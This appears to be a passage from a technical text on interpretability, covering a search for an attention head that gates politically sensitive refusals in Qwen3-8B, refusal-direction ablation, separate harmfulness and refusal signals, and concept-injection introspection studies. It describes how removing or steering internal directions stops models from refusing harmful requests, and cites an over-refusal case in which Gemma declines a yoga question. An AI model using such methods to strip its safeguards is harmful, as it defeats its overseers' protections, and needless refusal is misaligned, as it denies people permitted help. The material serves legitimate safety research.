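To refuse a request, a chat model has to recognize what the request is about, and a later computation has to turn that information into a refusal. A gate between these two steps could determine the answer while contributing almost nothing directly to the output. *How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026) looked for such a gate in Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba that refuses or slants its answers to some questions about Chinese politics. The search led to a single attention head, L17.H17 (layer 17, head 17), though the latest version of the paper makes weaker claims about this head than earlier versions did.

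### Matched prompts and four measurements

The experiments use pairs of prompts with the same form. One prompt asks what happened at Tiananmen Square in 1989, for example, and its control asks the same about the Berlin Wall. Frank searched for the gate on 24 pairs and repeated the main tests on 120, with eight pairs for each of 15 political topics. There were four measurements:

1. *Output DLA.* This is direct logit attribution as defined earlier, with the logit of the answer's first word subtracted from the average for common refusal words such as "Sorry". Heads rank by how much this differs, on average, between sensitive and control prompts.
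2. *Directional intervention.* Each head's output has a component along a direction $q$ associated with political sensitivity. The intervention replaces the output $z$ with $z - 5\langle z, q\rangle q$. If $q$ has length 1, this turns a component of size $k$ into $-4k$, so it reverses and enlarges the component instead of removing it.
3. *Activation interchange.* One head's activation moves from the control run into the sensitive run, or the other way round. These are noising and denoising under another name.
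4. *Knockout.* The head's output becomes zero, and the DLA of selected later heads shows how far they depend on it.

Directional intervention and interchange both need a number for how far the model's answer has shifted. For each pair, Frank had the model write a short continuation $y$ of the control prompt. Let $\ell(p)$ be the average negative log-likelihood per token of $y$ after prompt $p$, which is low when $y$ is likely. The continuation is normally less likely after the sensitive prompt $s$ than after the control $c$, which leaves a gap $G = \ell(s) - \ell(c)$. The interchange scores of head $h$ are

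$$N_h = \ell(s) - \ell(s;\, h \leftarrow c), \qquad S_h = \ell(c;\, h \leftarrow s) - \ell(c).$$

Necessity is the percentage of the gap that disappears when the head behaves as it did on the control prompt. Sufficiency is the percentage that appears when only the head behaves as it did on the sensitive prompt. Each percentage is the average change divided by the average gap.

Earlier versions of the paper described both scores as changes in DLA. The percentages for the models tested have not changed since, so Frank seems to have corrected the description without rerunning the experiments.

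### What the tests found in Qwen3-8B

L17.H17 ranks 149th of the model's 1,152 heads by output DLA on the 24 pairs and 292nd on the 120 pairs. But it has the strongest combination of necessity (1.13%) and sufficiency (0.34%) among the ten heads tested by interchange. To check whether this could be chance, Frank multiplied the two average effects and recomputed the product 10,000 times, flipping the signs of randomly chosen pairs each time. None of the ten heads reached the observed value in any of the recomputations.

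Several heads in layers 22 and 23 are necessary but hardly sufficient. Frank calls them amplifiers because they strengthen a signal that must start elsewhere. Zeroing L17.H17 lowered the direct contributions of five of the six later heads examined by 5% to 26%. The contribution of the sixth, L22.H6, rose enough to offset about 30% of the combined loss.

Zeroing any head in the middle of a network disturbs the heads after it, so these figures need a baseline. In a smaller trial on 20 pairs, zeroing L17.H17 reduced the later contributions by 10.5% on average. For ten random heads at similar depths, the average reduction was 3.9% and the largest was 7.7%. L17.H17 has an unusually large effect on the later heads, but zeroing a random head produces more than a third of that effect on average.

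The attention patterns fit the proposed roles. On a sensitive prompt, L17.H17 attends mainly to the sensitive word, and on the control prompt it attends to generic punctuation. The amplifiers attend to formatting and position tokens on both prompts.

### How low the gate really ranks

Earlier versions emphasised that the gate contributes under 1% of output DLA. A head with a share below 1% can still have about ten times the average, which is 0.09% across 1,152 heads. The strongest amplifier, L22.H7, also has a share below 1%, and it ranks fifth.

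The rank is better evidence. A researcher who examined only the top 100 heads by DLA would miss L17.H17 on either set of prompts. The head ranks between 277th and 314th under four closely related definitions of the refusal-minus-answer direction, so its position doesn't depend on one choice of words. Even so, 292nd of 1,152 is just outside the top quarter, which makes the head's score unremarkable but still higher than most.

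L17.H17 ranks much higher when heads are scored against an internal target. Frank projected the outputs of the heads in layers 0 to 17 onto a residual-stream direction that separates sensitive from control prompts, and L17.H17 came second. An earlier version of the paper contrasted this with the head's low rank at the output and concluded that later heads amplify the gate's signal until its own share is negligible. The latest version drops that argument. Later layers don't change what a head has already written, and its rank can fall just because more heads are being compared. The evidence that later heads depend on L17.H17 comes from the knockout.

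The interchange test covered only the ten heads with the largest effects under directional intervention on the 24 pairs. Some of the other 1,142 heads may have higher interchange scores. The significance test accounts for the choice among the ten heads but doesn't apply to the rest.

### Two problems with the interchange score

The continuation $y$ comes from the control prompt. In the Tiananmen example, it is presumably about the Berlin Wall, so even a model that answered frankly would be unlikely to give it in response to the Tiananmen question. The gap $G$ therefore reflects both refusal and the difference in subject between the two prompts. A head that only carries the subject of the question to later positions could pass both the necessity and the sufficiency test. This objection applies less to the knockout results, because they measure contributions towards refusal words.

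Qwen3-8B also refuses few of the 120 sensitive prompts. Frank had three language models label the answers and took the majority label. By that label, the model refused all eight prompts about Tiananmen, one of the eight about Falun Gong (a banned spiritual movement), and none on the other 13 topics. All eight answers about Hong Kong were factual, while those about Tibet were half factual and half slanted. Two human raters used a looser standard for refusals but still counted only 22 and 44 among the 120 answers.

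The average scores therefore mostly describe questions that the model answers. If L17.H17 mattered only for the Tiananmen prompts, and the gap were the same size for every pair, its necessity there would be 15 times the average, or about 17%. Scores for the refused prompts alone would be useful.

### Phi-4-mini, Gemma-2-2B and nine other models

Frank ran all four measurements on two more small models, Microsoft's Phi-4-mini and Google's Gemma-2-2B:

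| | Qwen3-8B | Phi-4-mini | Gemma-2-2B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proposed gate | L17.H17 | L13.H7 | L13.H2 |
| Necessity | 1.13% | 3.4% | 8.4% |
| Head with the largest effect under directional intervention | L22.H7 | L13.H7 | L13.H2 |
| Later heads that clearly lost contribution after the knockout | 5 of 6 | 3 of 5 | 2 of 3 |

In Phi-4-mini and Gemma-2-2B, ranking heads by directional intervention alone would have put the proposed gate first. The Phi-4-mini gate is also noticeable at the output, where it adds 0.74 towards refusal on sensitive prompts, about half as much as the 1.45 from the top amplifier, L16.H13. The Qwen3-8B gate contributes −0.04, slightly against refusal. The mismatch between a head's direct contribution and its influence is therefore mainly a finding about Qwen3-8B.

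In Phi-4-mini, removing the gate raises the contribution of L16.H13, so this head apparently either has another source of input or partly compensates for the loss.

An earlier version counted three of five heads in Gemma-2-2B as suppressed. One of the three, L12.H3, comes before the gate in layer 13, so it can't receive input from the gate. Its DLA still changed because removing the gate alters the final residual stream, which changes the scale that the last normalisation step applies to every head. The latest version leaves out both heads that precede the gate. A change of scale could also explain part, but not all, of the Qwen3-8B result, because it would change every head's contribution by roughly the same percentage, whereas the losses ranged from 5% to 26%.

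Nine other models, with up to 72 billion parameters, were tested with output DLA, directional intervention and interchange, but not the knockout. Earlier versions of the paper overstated the results by reporting the same gate-and-amplifier arrangement in all twelve models. In Llama-3.2-3B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-72B, the head with the highest interchange score is in the last layer, so it has no later heads to trigger. In Llama-3.3-70B, the chosen head has slightly negative sufficiency. The latest version describes these nine results as screens for candidates.

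### Removing the gate rarely stops a refusal

All the scores so far are internal measurements or likelihoods of a fixed text. Whether the model still refuses is a separate question, and for Phi-4-mini Frank tested it directly. The model answered 120 prompts under six conditions, and human raters who didn't know the condition judged 33 answers from each:

| Heads altered in Phi-4-mini | Refusals out of 33 |
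| --- | --- |
| None | 33 |
| The gate, L13.H7 | 32 |
| Ten heads across several layers | 8 |
| 26 heads, from an earlier analysis | 14 |

The 33 answers in the second row are enough to show that refusal doesn't usually depend on this head, but too few to rule out a modest effect. A 95% interval for the share of refusals lost extends to about 15%. The fall to eight is far too large to be due to chance, and on the 15 prompts in both samples, 11 answers changed from refusal to non-refusal and none changed the other way. Frank chose this reduced sample only after one rater had started work, but did so without reference to the answers or the ratings.

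The group of 26 heads had a smaller effect than the group of ten. Frank had described the larger group as a mixture, and a separate analysis of Phi-4-mini found some heads that promote refusal and others that suppress it. Removing both kinds together could cancel some of the effect.

Gemma-2-2B's gate has the highest necessity of the twelve models, and later heads measurably depend on it. But altering all the bands of heads thought to be involved reduced refusals only from 30 to 29 out of 30, by an automatic count. Internal scores also predicted individual answers poorly in Phi-4-mini. Across 96 altered runs, the change in an internal refusal-related signal had a correlation of 0.43 with whether the model refused. Almost all of this came from differences between conditions, and within a condition the correlation was −0.09.

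### A gate in a weak sense, and not a bottleneck

In the toy network at the beginning, corrupting the gate removed nearly the whole output. L17.H17 resembles that gate in that it responds to the content of the prompt, its activation shifts the model towards or away from the control answer, and several later heads write less towards refusal without it. But those heads lose at most a quarter of their contribution. The state of L17.H17 influences how strongly they act, but saying that it determines whether they act at all would be an exaggeration. The word "trigger", which Frank also uses, exaggerates in the same way if readers take it to mean that nothing happens without L17.H17.

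On this evidence, L17.H17 isn't a bottleneck. Swapping it closes about 1% of the gap between sensitive and control prompts, so most of the prompt's influence takes other routes, some of them through MLP blocks. On an internal measure of the routing signal, swapping the most influential MLP blocks had effects of 5.2 to 8.7, compared with about 2 for the gate. In Phi-4-mini, the group of ten heads comes closer, because most refusals stop without it. But eight refusals remained, and nobody has shown that all ten heads are needed.

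Frank controlled refusals more successfully by changing the residual stream just before the gate. Subtracting a large enough multiple of the average difference between sensitive and control activations there reduced Qwen3-8B's refusals on the Tiananmen prompts from eight out of eight to zero. The residual stream at that point is a control point, and changing it affects every later component that reads that direction, including the MLP blocks. Frank also found that the proposed gates have much less influence when a request is encoded, and that the models mostly don't refuse such requests.

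### Detecting a topic and acting on it

The search for a gate began with an earlier paper, *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026), which compared how well models recognise politically sensitive questions with how they respond to them. It measured recognition with a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts a label, here "sensitive" or "control", from a model's internal activations.

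A probe's training accuracy can be misleading. Frank had 48 prompts and, in Qwen3-8B, 4,096 activation values for each. With so many values and so few examples, a linear classifier can separate any two groups, and it scored 100% on its training prompts even after Frank shuffled the labels. Training the probe on five topics and testing it on a sixth is more informative. Shuffled labels then gave about 50%, and the true labels gave the results below. The last column is from a separate test in which human raters judged each model's answers to 32 sensitive questions in Chinese.

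| Model | Accuracy on unseen topics | Commonest kind of answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.0% | Propaganda (94%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 93.8% | Propaganda (78%) |
| GLM-4-9B | 94.8% | Accurate (88%) |
| Phi-4-mini | 99.0% | Evasive (59%) |

The accuracies are somewhat inflated because each unseen topic had only two to eight prompts, and Frank reported the layer that did best on them. Averaged over a range of middle and late layers fixed in advance, accuracy falls to 78.8% for GLM-4-9B and 83.3% for Phi-4-mini. Both are still far above chance, and there is no sign that the topics are harder to detect in models that answer accurately than in those that produce propaganda. A related model, GLM-Z1-9B, answered all 32 sensitive questions in English but refused three of 16 in Chinese, so the same network can respond to the same subject in different ways.

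This supports a distinction between detecting content and acting on it. It doesn't show that all four models store accurate information about the relevant history, since a probe can detect that a question concerns Tiananmen even if the model stores incorrect facts about it. The information a probe decodes also may not affect the model's answer.

To test this, Frank removed the direction that separates sensitive from control prompts. The paper reports that this restores accurate answers in three of four models, but the numbers are small. In a panel of 32 answers, accurate ones rose from 15 to 17 and evasive ones fell from six to four. The exception, Qwen3-8B, stopped refusing but often named the wrong event, such as Pearl Harbor instead of Tiananmen. In that model, the direction evidently carries knowledge of the topic as well as a signal to censor it.

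Refusal is also only one way a model can handle a sensitive topic. The two Qwen3.5 models in the study refused none of 16 sensitive questions in Chinese, and an automatic judge gave their answers the highest possible score for slant. Output DLA aimed at refusal words would find little in these models, even though their answers on the topic are tightly controlled.

### The refusal direction

The best-known earlier result on refusal seems to conflict with the finding that no single head matters much. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. At each layer, and at each token between the end of the user's instruction and the start of the answer, they subtracted the mean activation on harmless instructions from the mean on harmful ones. Each difference was a candidate direction,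 and for each model they kept the one that best suppressed refusals when removed and best caused them when added, with little effect on other behaviour.

For a unit vector $\hat r$ along this direction, removal means replacing every residual-stream activation $x$ with

$$x' = x - \hat r\,\hat r^{\mathsf T} x$$

at all layers and all positions. On 100 harmful instructions, which the models normally refuse nearly always, refusals fell sharply. Adding the direction at a single layer made the models refuse harmless instructions too. Asked for the health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B declined on the ground that yoga can be dangerous.

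These results are compatible with the head experiments because removing a head deletes only what that head writes, while removing the direction deletes what every component writes along it. Backup heads and parallel MLP blocks therefore can't supply the same signal when the direction is removed. This is how a behaviour can depend heavily on one direction in the residual stream even if it hardly depends on any single head that writes to it.

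Removing the direction doesn't always stop refusals. When Arditi and colleagues edited the weights of Llama-2 7B to remove it, harmful requests succeeded 79.9% of the time without the model's default system prompt (standing instructions before the user's message) and only 22.6% of the time with it. A replication in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) reduced refusals of harmful requests from 68% to 20%. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computes a separate direction for each category of request and argues that one direction doesn't account for all refusals.

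The refusal direction can also have very low salience. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) ranked the dimensions of the residual stream in OLMo-3-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, by how much activations vary along them. The refusal direction was in the lowest tenth. A researcher using principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variance, would probably discard it, but removing it reduced the refusal rate on the test prompts from 25% to zero. This fits the idea of a low-salience bottleneck better than L17.H17 does, although the salience score here is variance and the part is a direction that many components write to.

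### Harmfulness and refusal as separate signals

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that models have distinct representations of the two. They could be confused because the refusal direction comes from comparing harmful with harmless requests. According to *HARC* (2026), the difference depends partly on where one measures. The same subtraction gives a harmfulness direction at the last token of the user's instruction and a refusal direction at the tokens after it.

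Adding the harmfulness direction makes models treat harmless instructions as harmful, while adding the refusal direction tends to produce a refusal without changing whether the model classes the request as harmful. Zhao and colleagues also report cases in which a model refuses a request that it internally classes as harmless, so a monitor that reads only one of the two signals can be wrong about the other.

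Reblitz-Richardson studied what refusal responds to. In OLMo-3, removing the refusal direction barely changed the model's moral judgements, whose score fell from 0.75 to 0.73. Reblitz-Richardson then took 42 pairs of matched requests and patched progressively larger parts of the model's moral representations from one request into the other. Larger patches changed moral judgement more, but had no further effect on refusal once they included a single direction for harm. About three-quarters of what drives refusal lay outside the moral representations. In Llama-3.1-8B, refusals did depend on broader moral content, so the OLMo-3 result doesn't hold for all chat models.

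*From Detection to Refusal* (2026) tested the link between the two signals at the level of heads. It swapped the outputs of an entire group of heads that detect harmful content between paired harmful and neutral prompts, then measured how much a second group, the refusal heads, wrote along the refusal direction. In five of six models, the refusal heads' output shifted with the swap in both directions. The swap accounted for only part of the difference between harmful and neutral prompts, 19.5–34.6% in one direction and 39.4–70.6% in the other. These shares are much larger than the 1.13% for L17.H17, but the two experiments measure different outputs, so the figures aren't strictly comparable.

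## Features that hold back a model's report of an injected thought

Some components are active by default and suppress a behaviour until something deactivates them, unlike the proposed refusal gate in Qwen3-8B, which responds when a sensitive word appears. The best-studied example comes from experiments on whether a language model can report that a researcher has altered its activations.

### The concept-injection experiment

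Jack Lindsey of Anthropic introduced the experiment in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), using the company's Claude models. Macar, Yang and colleagues repeated it in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) to find the components responsible, mainly using Gemma3-27B, an open Google model with 62 layers.

To get a vector for a concept such as bread, they gave the model the prompt "Tell me about bread", recorded the residual stream $h_c$ at the last token, and subtracted the average $\bar h$ for 100 unrelated nouns. In a new conversation, they then added a multiple of this vector to the stream:

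$$v_c = h_c - \bar h, \qquad h \leftarrow h + \alpha v_c.$$

In most experiments, they did this at layer 37 with $\alpha = 4$. The user tells the model that a researcher will inject a "thought" on half of the trials, then asks, "Do you detect an injected thought?" The user also asks what the thought is about. A second language model grades the answer.

Macar and colleagues concentrated on detection, meaning whether the model says that there was an injection, because it is more surprising than naming the concept. Adding a vector for bread to the residual stream naturally makes the word "bread" more likely, but the vector has no obvious connection with the answer "yes".

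Across 500 concepts, Gemma3-27B reported an injection on 38.2% of the trials that had one. The rate was 100% for garlic, 97% for trees and zero for 63 concepts, including silk and mirrors. The model never reported an injection on control trials, but this result depends on the trial number in the prompt. Macar and colleagues used the numbers 1 to 10, and found that "Trial 30" reliably made the model claim to detect apples.

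The ability to detect an injected thought appears during post-training. The base version of Gemma3-27B reported an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. The first version of OLMo-3.1-32B to tell the two cases apart was the one trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

### Features that favour "No"

Macar and colleagues first replaced the output of one block at a time with its average from runs without an injection. Replacing the output of the MLP block in layer 45 had the largest effect, lowering detection from 39.0% to 24.2%. Replacing the output of any attention layer had little effect. They then examined the MLP blocks with transcoders, which are separately trained models that approximate a block's computation using learned features.

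For each feature $f$ they computed a signed DLA,

$$\text{DLA}_f = a_f\; d_f \cdot (u_{\text{Yes}} - u_{\text{No}}),$$

where $a_f$ is the feature's activation, $d_f$ is the vector it writes to the stream, and $u_{\text{Yes}}$ and $u_{\text{No}}$ are the columns of the unembedding matrix for the two answers. A negative score means that the feature favours "No". They took the 200 most negative features and called them gates. In ordinary text, many of these respond to words that come just before a "no". The top-ranked one, in layer 45, responds to phrases such as "heck no".

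An injection lowers the activity of these features, so "ablation" has an unusual meaning in the study. Ablating a gate means setting its activation to the value from the run without an injection, which turns it back up. Setting it to zero would turn it off and presumably make "Yes" more likely.

Restoring the gates in this way, a form of noising, cut detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. In the opposite experiment, Macar and colleagues copied the gates' suppressed activations into runs without an injection. The model then claimed to detect an injection on up to 25.1% of these trials.

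As a group, the gates therefore come much closer to a bottleneck than any single refusal head does. About three-quarters of the detections disappear when the gates are not suppressed, and suppressing the gates alone produces detections at almost two-thirds of the usual rate. Information about which concept was injected mostly takes other routes. When Macar and colleagues started the model's answer with "Yes, I detect an injected thought", it named the right concept 57.7% of the time, and 46.2% of the time with the gates restored.

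Unlike the gate in the toy network, these features lower the "Yes" answer themselves, so "inhibitory component" describes them better.

### Hundreds of thousands of weak evidence carriers

The top gate is most active when there is no injection, and its activity falls whether the researcher adds a concept vector or subtracts it. A plot of its activity against injection strength looks like an upside-down V. One transcoder feature can't produce this shape from the injected vector alone. Its activation is roughly $\max(0,\, c + ks)$, where $s$ is the injection strength, and this can fall in one direction of $s$ but not in both. (The normalisation before each block complicates this slightly.)

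Two earlier features can solve the problem. Suppose that one has activation $\max(0, s)$, the other has $\max(0, -s)$, and each inhibits the gate with strength $k$. The gate's activation is then

$$g = \max\big(0,\; c - k\max(0,s) - k\max(0,-s)\big) = \max(0,\; c - k|s|),$$

which falls on both sides of zero. To respond to many different concepts, the gate needs many such inputs, each covering its own direction.

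Macar and colleagues searched for features that become more active as the injection gets stronger, correlate with the model's answers and have output vectors that suppress the top gates. They called these features evidence carriers. Some are specific to a topic, such as a feature for geological terms that responds to an injection of "granite". Others respond to interjections or informal transitions. Evidence carriers are most common in layer 38, immediately after the injection, whereas the gates are in layers 45 to 61.

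The 441,000 evidence carriers make up about 7% of the transcoder features in the layers after the injection. Ablating them all, again by restoring their values from the uninjected run, reduced detection from 38.6% to 13.8%. Detection fell gradually, and no small group of carriers accounted for most of the drop. Copying all their injected activations into an uninjected run raised detection to only about 10.5%.

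The evidence that carriers inhibit gates is more direct. For six concepts, ablating the carriers roughly doubled the top gate's activity, from about 1,700–2,300 to 3,800–5,950, while ablating features only weakly connected to the gate changed it little. Ablating the carriers had the same effect for "monuments", a concept the model never detects, so the carriers inhibit the gate there too, but apparently not enough for detection. Across concepts, the gate's activity correlates at only −0.23 with detection, so no single gate predicts the answer well.

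Removing the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues described can also overcome the default "No". At a lower injection strength, this raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false reports from zero to 7.3%. The top gate still responded to injections as usual, so it isn't simply part of the refusal mechanism.

Macar and colleagues also trained a single vector that, when added at layer 29, raised detection by 75 percentage points on new concepts without causing false reports. The vector is an effective control point, but it doesn't improve the model's reports about itself in general. With the vector added, the model recognised text that a researcher had written on its behalf only 16.1% of the time, down from 36.3%.

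### Why the sign of an attribution matters

Macar and colleagues also tested the features that contribute most to the answer "Yes", which a researcher would naturally use to explain it. Ablating the 200 features with the most positive DLA didn't noticeably change detection, and copying their activations into a clean run produced almost no detection.

A feature could favour "Yes" and still fail this test for at least two reasons. It might be equally active with and without an injection, so swapping its activation between the runs would change nothing. Or the injection might activate it too weakly to overcome the default answer. The second explanation is more plausible for some of the 200, because Macar and colleagues note that injections activate features for emphatic interjections, and several of these features are on the list.

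Like the negative name movers in GPT-2 Small, the gates are missing from any list that keeps only positive scores. Their scores can also be misleadingly small if a researcher looks only at the run in which the behaviour occurs. Suppose that each unit of a gate's activity lowers the "Yes" logit by 0.1 relative to "No", and that an injection reduces its activity from 10 to 2:

| Quantity | DLA towards "Yes" |
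| --- | --- |
| Without the injection | −1.0 |
| With the injection | −0.2 |
| Change caused by the injection | +0.8 |

In the run where the model says "Yes", the gate seems to be a minor component that favours the wrong answer. But the change in its contribution from the other run is large and positive, because its drop in activity is one reason for the answer. Scoring this change, as Frank did for refusal heads, would rank such a gate near the top even among positive contributors.

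This case partly contradicts the general worry about DLA, since a simple DLA ranking found the controlling features. The ranking worked because these features, the gates, write directly to the answer. The upstream evidence carriers are the components with small individual effects. However, Macar and colleagues used DLA to choose the candidates, so we can't tell from their experiment whether DLA missed other gates that act through later components. Restoring the 200 gates doesn't remove all detections, so such gates may exist.

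### Gate heads and router heads

In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) looked for attention heads with a similar role. Their prompt lists ten labelled tokens. They inject a concept vector at one of these tokens or at none, and the model must answer with the affected token's label or "none". They take the answer to be whichever of the eleven permitted responses has the highest logit at the first output position, so they don't need a second model to interpret it.

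Zou and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B with six sets of labels, some in shuffled order. On average, the models named the right position on 54%, 44% and 66% of injected trials, respectively, compared with 10% for random guesses among the positions. These figures are for concepts the researchers selected because the models located them well. The models' "none" answers were less reliable than Gemma3-27B's "No" answers. For example, Llama-3.1-8B named a position on 37% of trials without an injection.

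Zou and colleagues searched for a group of heads that affect whether the model reports a change, instead of testing heads one at a time. They gave every head in a range of middle layers an adjustable score, then copied the final-token outputs of the 32 highest-scoring heads from an injected run into a clean one. They used gradients to adjust the scores so that the chosen group would produce more position reports, and repeated the process. They also ran a separate search in the opposite direction, for heads whose clean outputs would suppress reports in an injected run.

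The resulting 32 gate heads make up 2.8% to 4.2% of each model's heads. Copying their outputs from a clean run into an injected one raised the share of "none" answers from 37.7% to 81.5% in Qwen3-4B, from 25.3% to 60.7% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 23.8% to 80.7% in Gemma-3-12B. Random groups of 32 heads from the same layers had less effect in validation tests. Choosing only 16 heads was not enough to clearly outperform random groups in both directions in all three models.

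The heads that select the position were easier to find. Zou and colleagues replaced each head's output separately and measured the loss of accuracy. Replacing most heads made almost no difference, but replacing one or two in a later layer of each model reduced accuracy noticeably more. These are the router heads. After an injection, they attend more strongly to the token just after the affected one. When Zou and colleagues forced these heads to attend to the token after a different candidate, the models named that candidate on 63%, 70% and 36% of trials, more often than any other answer.

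### The crossed intervention

If gate heads control whether the model reports a change and router heads control where, then patching the two groups from different runs should separate their effects. The table shows how often each model named any position when Zou and colleagues started from a run without an injection:

| Source of gate outputs | Source of router outputs | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
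| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean run | Clean run | 10.6% | 37.2% | 12.2% |
| Clean run | Injected run | 14.1% | 42.7% | 9.8% |
| Injected run | Clean run | 36.2% | 67.7% | 42.7% |
| Injected run | Injected run | 50.3% | 73.7% | 61.7% |

Another test combined gate-head outputs from an injection at one position with router-head outputs from an injection at another. The models named the position used for the router heads on 38% to 40% of trials and the position used for the gate heads on only 3% to 5%. So the gate heads have a large effect on whether the model names a position but very little effect on which one it names.

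Zou and colleagues describe the relationship as gating, and the figures for Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-12B support this. In Qwen3-4B, injected router outputs add 14 percentage points when the gate outputs are also injected, but only 3.5 when the gate outputs are clean. In Llama-3.1-8B, injected router outputs add about 6 points either way, so the routers and gates seem to contribute separately to the decision to report. In all three models, the gate heads partly determine that decision.

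A further analysis shows why some concepts are easier to locate than others. The change in a gate head's attention score for position $t$ splits exactly into two parts,

$$\Delta s_t = \frac{\Delta k_t \cdot q' + k_t \cdot \Delta q}{\sqrt{d}},$$

where $k_t$ is the original key, $q'$ is the query in the injected run, $\Delta$ marks a change caused by the injection, and $d$ is the dimension of the head. Removing the first part, in which the query reads the changed keys, reduced accuracy more than removing the second.

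The largest component of the change in the keys was only 1.08 to 1.22 times as large for concepts that the models located well as for other concepts, but its projection onto the query was 1.20 to 1.80 times as large. The size of a change in activations is therefore a poor guide to whether later components respond to it, and a salience score based on size alone would miss most of the difference between the two groups.

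### Two different results on attention

Macar and colleagues found that no single attention head or layer mattered much, while Zou and colleagues found influential groups of heads in three models. The experiments differ in several ways, so the findings conflict less than they appear to.

The two tasks make different demands on attention. Zou and colleagues inject at one of the listed tokens and read the answer at the end of the prompt, so the signal has to travel through attention, the only part of the model that can move information between positions. Macar and colleagues don't ask the model to locate anything. Many of their evidence carriers are active at the last token of the prompt in the layer right after the injection, which suggests that the signal has to cross few positions or none.

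Zou and colleagues also used smaller models and injected thoughts in the first few layers, while Macar and colleagues injected them more than halfway through Gemma3-27B. Heads in many more attention layers can respond to an early injection than to a late one.

The difference in method may matter even more. Macar and colleagues removed whole attention layers one at a time, so heads in the other layers could have compensated. They tested individual heads without ablating them. For 50 heads with high gradient-based scores, they trained a linear classifier to predict from the residual stream whether the model would detect a concept, and compared its accuracy before and after the head added its output. Accuracy didn't improve, but a head can influence the answer without making it easier for a linear classifier to predict.

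Most heads also had almost no effect on their own in Zou and colleagues' tests, which found the gate heads only by searching four to eight layers jointly. If Gemma3-27B has a similar group, testing one layer at a time could easily miss it. Macar and colleagues mention redundancy as a possible explanation, and a separate attribution analysis gave high scores to attention in layers 39 and 61 for several concepts. They leave the role of attention open, and Zou and colleagues leave open the role of MLP blocks. Running the joint search on Gemma3-27B with the original yes-or-no question would help show whether the task or the method explains the difference.

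### The causal-bypass objection

Even a complete circuit from the injection to the answer might not show that the model is reporting on its internal state. Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM Introspection Need to Rule Out Causal Bypassing*, point out that an intervention can cause an accurate report through a path that bypasses the state being reported. For example, fine-tuning a model to take risks might separately teach it to describe itself as risk-seeking.

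Morris and Plunkett originally argued that concept injection avoids this problem, at least for detection, because a vector for a concept such as text in capital letters has nothing to do with being injected. A commenter on their post objected that the vector might make the model inclined to mention the concept, and that answering "yes" to a question about injected thoughts gives it an opportunity to do so. Morris and Plunkett accepted that this might happen and added a note to their argument.

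Lindsey responded with a prompt that lets the model talk about any concept it chooses if it detects nothing. The results were similar, even though the model no longer had to say "yes" to mention the concept. Macar and colleagues obtained moderate detection and no false reports with the same kind of prompt and with one that penalises any mention of a concept. These results are good evidence against the commenter's explanation, though they don't exclude every kind of bypass.

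An injection might also make "yes" more likely whatever the question. According to Macar and colleagues, Victor Godet found in 2025 that injections into Mistral-22B raised the "yes" logit by similar amounts for the question about injected thoughts and for control questions such as "Do you believe that 1+1=3?" A lack of false reports on uninjected trials doesn't answer this objection, because those trials have no injection to push the model towards "yes".

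Macar and colleagues tested whether the model says "yes" whenever the injected vector points far enough along one fixed direction. If it did, a vector and its opposite couldn't both trigger detection. But when they took the difference between two well-detected concept vectors and injected both that difference and its opposite, both triggered detection in 23.3% of pairs. They think their results are hard to reconcile with a general bias towards "yes".

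The experiment rules out a single "yes" direction but not a broader bias toward "yes", which the gate circuit could produce. Many different disturbances suppress the gates, and the top gates respond to "no" in many kinds of ordinary text. Suppressing them could therefore make "yes" a more likely answer to other questions. A direct test would be to inject the same concepts while asking unrelated questions whose answer is "no", and measure whether the gates lose activity and the answers change.

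The ten-position task is less vulnerable to this objection, because a general tendency to avoid "none" wouldn't help the model name the right position. Zou and colleagues also injected random directions of the same size as the concept vectors. Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-12B located almost none of these, and Llama-3.1-8B located 6.7%, so a large disturbance isn't enough by itself for a model to locate the injection.

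Zou and colleagues conclude that the models don't have a general anomaly detector. The comparison is somewhat biased towards that conclusion, because they selected the concepts for high accuracy but didn't select the random directions. For a sample of poorly located concepts, accuracy in Qwen3-4B was 1.7%, not far above the 0.8% for random directions. But in Gemma-3-12B, accuracy was 18.3% for those concepts and zero for random directions, so the kind of direction clearly matters in that model.

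### Reports of natural and injected activity

A model may use different circuits to report an injection and to report activity that arises in normal use. Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, studied both kinds of report by training models to report simple internal quantities, such as the activation of one neuron at a given token. Researchers know the correct answer exactly and can change it during a run.

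After ordinary fine-tuning, the models' reports correlated strongly with the neuron's natural activation on new text. But when Tang and colleagues set that activation to a different value, the reports often did not follow it, especially for neurons in late layers at early tokens. The models had learned to predict the activation from other information that correlates with it, which is a case of causal bypass.

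Tang and colleagues reduced the problem by also replacing the activation at random during training and rewarding the model for reporting the new value. They then ablated the retrained models' attention heads one at a time. The heads that mattered for reporting natural values overlapped with those that mattered for injected values more than chance would predict, but only partly, and reports of natural values relied on more heads. Some heads acted as gates, attending to the relevant token only when the injected value was large. These gates were more common among the heads that mattered most for injected values. The gates that researchers find by injecting concepts may therefore matter less when a model reports on unaltered activity.

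## Attribution graphs that leave out attention and inactive features

Macar and colleagues ranked transcoder features by how much each contributes directly to an answer, then searched for what controls those features. An attribution graph combines these steps by mapping how a language model's learned features influence one another and the output on a single prompt. It therefore includes many of the indirect effects that direct logit attribution (DLA) leaves out. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the version developed at Anthropic.

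Attribution graphs treat where attention heads attend as fixed and include only features that are active on the prompt. A feature can therefore determine the answer by changing where heads attend, or by being inactive, without the graph showing this effect.

### From transcoder to graph

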